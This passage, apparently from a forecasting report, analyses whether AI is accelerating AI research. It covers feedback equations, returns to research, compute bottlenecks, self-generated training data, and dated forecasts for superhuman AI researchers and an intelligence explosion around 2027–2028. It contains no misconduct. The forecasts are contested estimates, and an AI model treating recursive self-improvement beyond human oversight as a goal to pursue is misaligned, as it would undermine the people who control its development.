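| The loss measurement is misleading (Ord, as Mowshowitz reports) | The break shrinks on other text or with a measure that doesn't depend on tokens | The same break on newly written prose, measured per character |

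OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which makes that range a convenient mark for the third row. Starting from 0.76 in November 2026, a model would reach 0.70 in the spring of 2027 if the loss fell by 0.156 a year, but not until the spring of 2028 at the long-run average of 0.04. Another burst of progress at OpenAI would make the comparison harder to interpret, and overfeed.news quotes the company as saying that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027.

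If the late-training explanation is right, the trend for each company that has not yet sped up should steepen once, when the company expands reinforcement learning, whether or not its researchers have good coding agents. If several companies instead speed up within the same few months, as agents improve, AI assistance becomes the better explanation.

### The share due to self-generated data

Neither break shows how much self-generated data contributed. METR's 80% covers everything AI did to speed up progress, including writing code, analyzing experiments and producing training data. If engineers design a loop in which a model generates and checks its own examples, the gain could count as AI's contribution or as an ordinary improvement in training methods, so some of it might be in the 20% that METR attributes to other causes.

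Cotra has estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. The estimate depends on how progress divides between compute and methods, because growth in training compute did not speed up and better methods have to supply the whole increase. Ho and colleagues attribute 46% of normal progress to compute and 54% to methods. To double the total, the contribution from methods has to rise from 54% to 154% of the old rate, which is 2.9 times as much. Cotra gets a similar range of 2.5 to 3.

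Cotra then assumes that researchers' labor and compute for experiments matter equally. With no extra compute, making methods improve 2.9 times as fast would then take about 8 times as much labor (2.9²). Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it, she puts the range at about 4 to 9 times, then raises her estimate to around 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Greenblatt had written in April, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that he thought even a fourfold gain was very unlikely.

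The calculation assumes that the whole gain came from faster research. If better self-generated data directly supplied 30% of the old rate of progress, research would have to supply 124% of that rate instead of 154%. That is 2.3 times its old contribution, which takes about 5 times as much labor instead of 8. A modest contribution from data would greatly reduce how productive the researchers need to be, so the speedup alone can't establish either figure.

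A controlled comparison could separate them. A developer would train three versions of its next model with the same design, the same human-written material and the same verifiers:

1. The first uses extra training data made by the developer's current best model.
2. The second uses data made in the same way by a model from a year earlier.
3. The third uses no model-made data and spends the saved compute on further training with human-made text and tasks.

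All three would have the same total compute, including what is used to generate and filter the data. They would also get equal help from AI-written code and AI-run experiments, so that help would not explain any differences between them.

The gap between the first and third versions measures the loop's total contribution. Even a large total wouldn't show acceleration, because most of it might already be in the trend. The gap between the first and second versions measures how much a year's improvement in the data-making model adds. If repeating the experiment a year later gave the same gap, say 4 index points both times, the loop would be part of the existing slope. If the gap grew from 4 points to 8 and other sources of progress held steady, the loop would be pushing capability above the trend.

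A cheaper version could follow Patel and Han's grid of recipes and text collections, but replace the seven collections with data from seven successive models. This would show whether newer models make better training data, and whether the answer depends on the recipe.

Small runs would not be conclusive for frontier models, because the value of data may change with scale. If a newer model both writes and judges the examples, the experiment has to vary the two roles separately to avoid misleading results. Recent web text also contains a lot of AI writing, so the third version would need older text or careful filtering to exclude it.

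The tests should include work that is hard to check. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where loops work best. Researchers can also improve models fastest on such tasks because they get quick feedback, so both explanations predict rapid progress on AECI. Their predictions differ more for ordinary prose and open-ended projects, where better research methods could still help but a loop without a good verifier should add little.

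## What feedback does to the shape of the curve

If AI speeds up AI research, the faster research could produce better models, which would speed up research again. Whether this keeps bending the capability curve upward depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how much a shortage of chips slows research, which is the subject of premise 5. The same mathematics applies, with some adjustments, to AI that makes training data, though most of the evidence is about AI that does research work.

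### The feedback equation

Let S be software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing, and let R be research effort. Economists usually assume that:

growth rate of S = c × R^a × S^(−b)

Here c is a constant, a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If a is 0.6, doubling effort raises the growth rate by 52%. If b is 0.5, each doubling of S lowers the growth rate by 29%.

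As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. S grows steadily when the extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each doubling of effort then produces a/b doublings of S, and this ratio is called the returns to research, r.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S and the equation becomes:

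growth rate of S = c × S^(a − b)

Growth accelerates only if a is larger than b, which means r is above 1. With an r of 1.2, doubling cumulative effort multiplies research capacity by 2^1.2, or 2.3, so the next doubling of effort takes less time. With an r of 0.7, capacity rises only 1.6-fold and the next doubling takes longer.

Each doubling of S takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes four months:

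| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | a = b (r = 1) | a = 0.35, b = 0.5 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 7% less | the same | 11% longer |
| First 10 doublings | 30 months | 40 months | 67 months |
| First 20 doublings | 45 months | 80 months | 256 months |
| No finite value | after 60 months | never | never |

The accelerating case reaches ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, only ten months before the steady case. The two cases diverge much more over the next ten doublings.

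Feedback speeds up growth even when r is below 1. If the number of chips keeps growing at a constant rate, S eventually grows 1/(1 − r) times as fast with full feedback as it would if research effort grew only as fast as the chips, or 3.3 times as fast when r is 0.7. On a logarithmic chart, the line becomes much steeper but stays straight.

The calculation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and treats research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do. Suppose every task is essential and people have to do 10% of the work. Even if AI did the rest instantly and all the researchers moved to that 10%, research could go only ten times as fast. Halving the human share would raise the limit to twenty times. More efficient models alone can't remove the limit, because running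 more copies of a model doesn't enable it to do new kinds of tasks.

### Where self-generated data fits

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) counts better synthetic data and training environments as software advances, along with better algorithms, so its equation can also describe a data-generation loop. In that case, R stands for the useful attempts that models generate and check, and a more efficient model produces more of them per chip. b reflects how quickly the model runs out of problems it can still learn from. If every round takes the same time and we measure gains in doublings of S, an r above 1 corresponds to a gain ratio above 1.

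The equation fits self-training poorly in three ways. It sets no ceiling on S, even if growth slows, whereas the longest self-training runs followed S-shaped curves. It treats every gain as permanent, but a set of problems that greatly improved one model may be too easy for the next. It also reduces software to a single number, although a loop built around a proof checker may improve mathematics and little else.

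In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if AI can improve only part of training, progress can accelerate for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt. For example, if training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, total efficiency would only double even if that part needed no compute at all. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so a feedback loop could speed up the search for better algorithms without speeding up most other work.

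### How well anyone knows r

Epoch AI researchers estimated r in 2024 from older kinds of software with longer records, and found it was below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that evidence of this kind makes values above 1 plausible for AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation by Davidson and Houlden, uses a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Outcomes across that range run from progress that quickly fades to very sharp acceleration. Davidson and Houlden say guesswork significantly influences their results.

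Cunningham and colleagues estimate r more directly. On a steady trend, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that both triple every year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. But the estimates they collect vary widely. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold for small pretraining runs to 10-fold for training as a whole, and estimates of yearly growth in company staff range from 2-fold to 3-fold. If efficiency grew tenfold while effort doubled, r would be 3.3. If effort tripled while efficiency grew only 2.5-fold, which is their figure for pretraining at frontier scale, r would be 0.8. It would also be below 1 if efficiency tripled but effort grew faster than that, for example because companies began using far more computing for AI coding agents.

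Because AI doesn't yet do all the research, they also ask how much research effort rises when models improve. Progress becomes self-sustaining if:

r × (rise in effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1

A unit of efficiency here is a 2.7-fold gain, worth about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the feedback to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026 but was getting stronger.

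That conclusion is fragile. If efficiency grows 6.5-fold a year instead of threefold, r is 1.7 and the threshold falls to 9%, the same as their estimate. But the inputs are linked, because estimates of faster algorithmic progress often come from assuming that compute explains less of the gain in capability, which would also lower the 6.5. The method also assumes a steady trend, which no longer holds once feedback becomes strong.

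### Faster than exponential, but never vertical

When r is above 1, the equation gives a curve that becomes vertical at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this depends on treating feedback as instantaneous. In reality, one AI system has to finish improving its successor before the successor can help. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. (Ord's r is a different quantity, 1 + a − b in the notation above.)

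If every generation takes at least a day, only a finite number of generations fit before any date. Each makes a finite improvement, so the curve can't become vertical, however large the improvements are. It can still rise faster than any exponential. For example, a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after, and so on will eventually outgrow any exponential without ever becoming infinite.

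The curve becomes vertical only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generations of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters little. Adding a fixed amount of capability each generation is enough if the total time is finite, but otherwise even a millionfold increase per generation won't make the curve vertical.

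Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly hit a floor. Pretraining takes months, and although an agent can rewrite its own tools in seconds, that is only a small part of what makes a model better. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI shortened each generation, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

The floor on generation time may take effect only once growth is already very fast. In the accelerating case above, the doubling time falls to a month after 45 months. If each generation doubled efficiency and took at least a month, growth would stop accelerating at that point but continue at 4,096-fold a year.

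Some measures could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests. Ord also doubts that unlimited effective compute would make today's kinds of models good at everything, because they might still do poorly on tasks whose outputs can't be scored automatically.

### Whether a fixed supply of chips caps the speed-up

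Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the time it takes to run experiments would be the main limit on how much automated research could speed up progress. Experiments already take most of the research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

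How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labor, E is compute for experiments and the two start out equally important, then:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1 the formula becomes R = √(L × E). With compute fixed, research effort rises like this:

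| Research labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8× | 2.7× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100 times as much | 2.0× | 5.3× | 10× | 30× |
| 10,000 times as much | 2.0× | 11× | 100× | 2,550× |
| Upper limit | 2× | 16× | none | none |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, labor and compute are substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the size of the leading AI models, they are complements. The results differ because the two models define an experiment differently. If a company has ten times as many chips but its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run far more small experiments but no more full-scale ones.

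The disagreement therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Better algorithms let the same chips train more models of a given ability, which eases the shortage if small models are good enough for testing. But a test at a tenth of full scale takes a tenth of a full run's compute, however good the algorithms become. If the most valuable ideas work only at large scale, small tests will miss them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with other researchers, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

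METR's assessment of Anthropic has narrowed the range a little. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress without faster growth in training compute is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labor barely helps. This evidence doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. The table shows why. With ten times as much labor, a σ of 0.8 and a σ of 1 give similar results, although only a σ of 0.8 implies a limit.

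Davidson thinks the report strengthens the case that better models supply much more research labor, and slightly strengthens the case that a given amount of research produces more progress than he had assumed. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is moderately more likely, but that it could still go either way.

The supply of chips may not stay fixed either. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and more data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model but leave it out of their calculation because it works more slowly.

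### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR has calculated what this implies about research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and that AI speeds up only the coding. With a σ of 1 between the two kinds of work:

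research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times the code then gives √8, or 2.8, times the research. Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on σ, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly:

| Substitution between coding and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult (σ = 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
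| Moderate (σ = 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| Easy (σ = 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend the time they save on that work, so only an enormous speed-up could explain so much extra code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up could explain it.

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Greenblatt has suggested that research output is roughly proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast produce 1.8 times as much research with the same chips. Ho and colleagues attribute only about 54% of normal progress to research on methods, and the rest to training compute. Eight times the code would therefore make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

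The true figure could be lower, because models may write more code than a person would to do the same thing. In an early METR trial, developers who could use AI added roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate was very uncertain. Dividing eight by 1.8 lowers the gain per researcher from 2.8 to 2.1. People also build things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and some of that code contributes almost nothing to research. The figure could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, but some of his colleagues at METR put less weight on the code figures.

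### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts with a more detailed version of this feedback. Its AI Futures Model has four linked steps:

1. People and AI agents write the code for experiments, and the agents' share grows as models improve.
2. The company turns code and compute into experiments. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much researchers learn from each one.
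3. What they learn raises software efficiency, but further gains get harder to find.
4. Efficiency and training compute together determine the capability of the next models, which then do more of the work in the first two steps.

The model predicts when AI will reach several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give it up. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is so useful for research as a whole that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

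The forecasters have to give the model an estimate of how far away the first milestone is. They originally used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers.

A simplified version of the programmer method works as follows. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, the forecast would be November 2027.

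### Forecasts from April 2025 to November 2026

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is set in 2027 because the team thought it the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion as 2028 and says other team members had medians up to the early 2030s.

For full automation of coding, the forecasts of the two main modelers moved as follows:

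| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row is for a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines it as an AI that could run 30 copies for every researcher at the company, using 5% of the company's compute, with each copy coding 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer.

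The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

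The medians then began to move earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, attributes the change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so he also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

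The August forecasts still covered a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same odds for June 2027 and October 2070. Lifland also pointed out that the model assumed progress in data would keep pace with progress in algorithms. He guessed that modeling data separately would make the dates slightly later, at least where developers can't rely on synthetic data.

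METR's report in November changed the forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result if AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a SAR in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

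They reached these dates by combining several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR | Includes further speed-up from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 | No |
| Extend the share of tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 | No |
| Extend growth in the research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Only through the past trend |
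| Davidson's simple model, if software progress can accelerate by itself | 2027 | Yes |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | Yes |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on Anthropic's figures or METR's analysis of them, so an error in either could move several dates in the same direction.

The February date needs particular caution. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. These were among the fastest their model produced, and such a speed-up had been very unlikely under that model. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. If the explanation is something the model leaves out, these fast simulations may be a poor guide to what happens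 next.

### The case against a SAR in 2027

An estimate that seemed very unlikely in advance may be wrong. Suppose that before the report, a forecaster put a 4% chance on the true speed-up being at least 1.7, and thinks METR's evidence would look the same 20% of the time if the true figure were lower. After the report, the forecaster should give the large speed-up a probability of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2), or 17%. If the evidence would look the same only 5% of the time, the probability is 45%. How much the forecaster should update therefore depends mainly on how reliable METR's judgment is.

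Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the most detailed case that AI's contribution is smaller. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that if experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate and nothing else changed, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast.

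Some of that extra growth might be an indirect effect of AI, since AI made the extra experiments worthwhile. But the source of the growth matters for a forecast, because a company can move chips from other work to experiments only until it runs out, and then it has to buy more.

Tadepalli also tests the claim that AI makes researchers seven times as fast, a figure he had used himself to explain METR's result. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company with such researchers should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing AI. He calculates that it should also prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing AI. He doubts that Anthropic's staff would accept either trade.

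OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, losing 30% of compute reduces research output by 15%, and researchers would have to work 1.3 times as fast to make up for it. Tadepalli estimates that working that much faster would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

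The survey is good evidence against very large gains at OpenAI, but it doesn't measure everything AI contributes. GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model, so the survey question leaves out whatever researchers gained from AI up to that point. The survey also provides little direct evidence about Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true gain was probably larger than the survey implies, though not much larger.

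The jump from automated research to AI that outperforms experts at everything is a separate problem. Tadepalli argues that METR's report provides no evidence about it, because the missing ingredient may be data from other fields, which better AI researchers can't necessarily produce. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction in their model, where efficiency can accelerate indefinitely while broader abilities don't, if each gain in efficiency adds less to those abilities than the last.

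In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default. But he would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR had arrived by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown.
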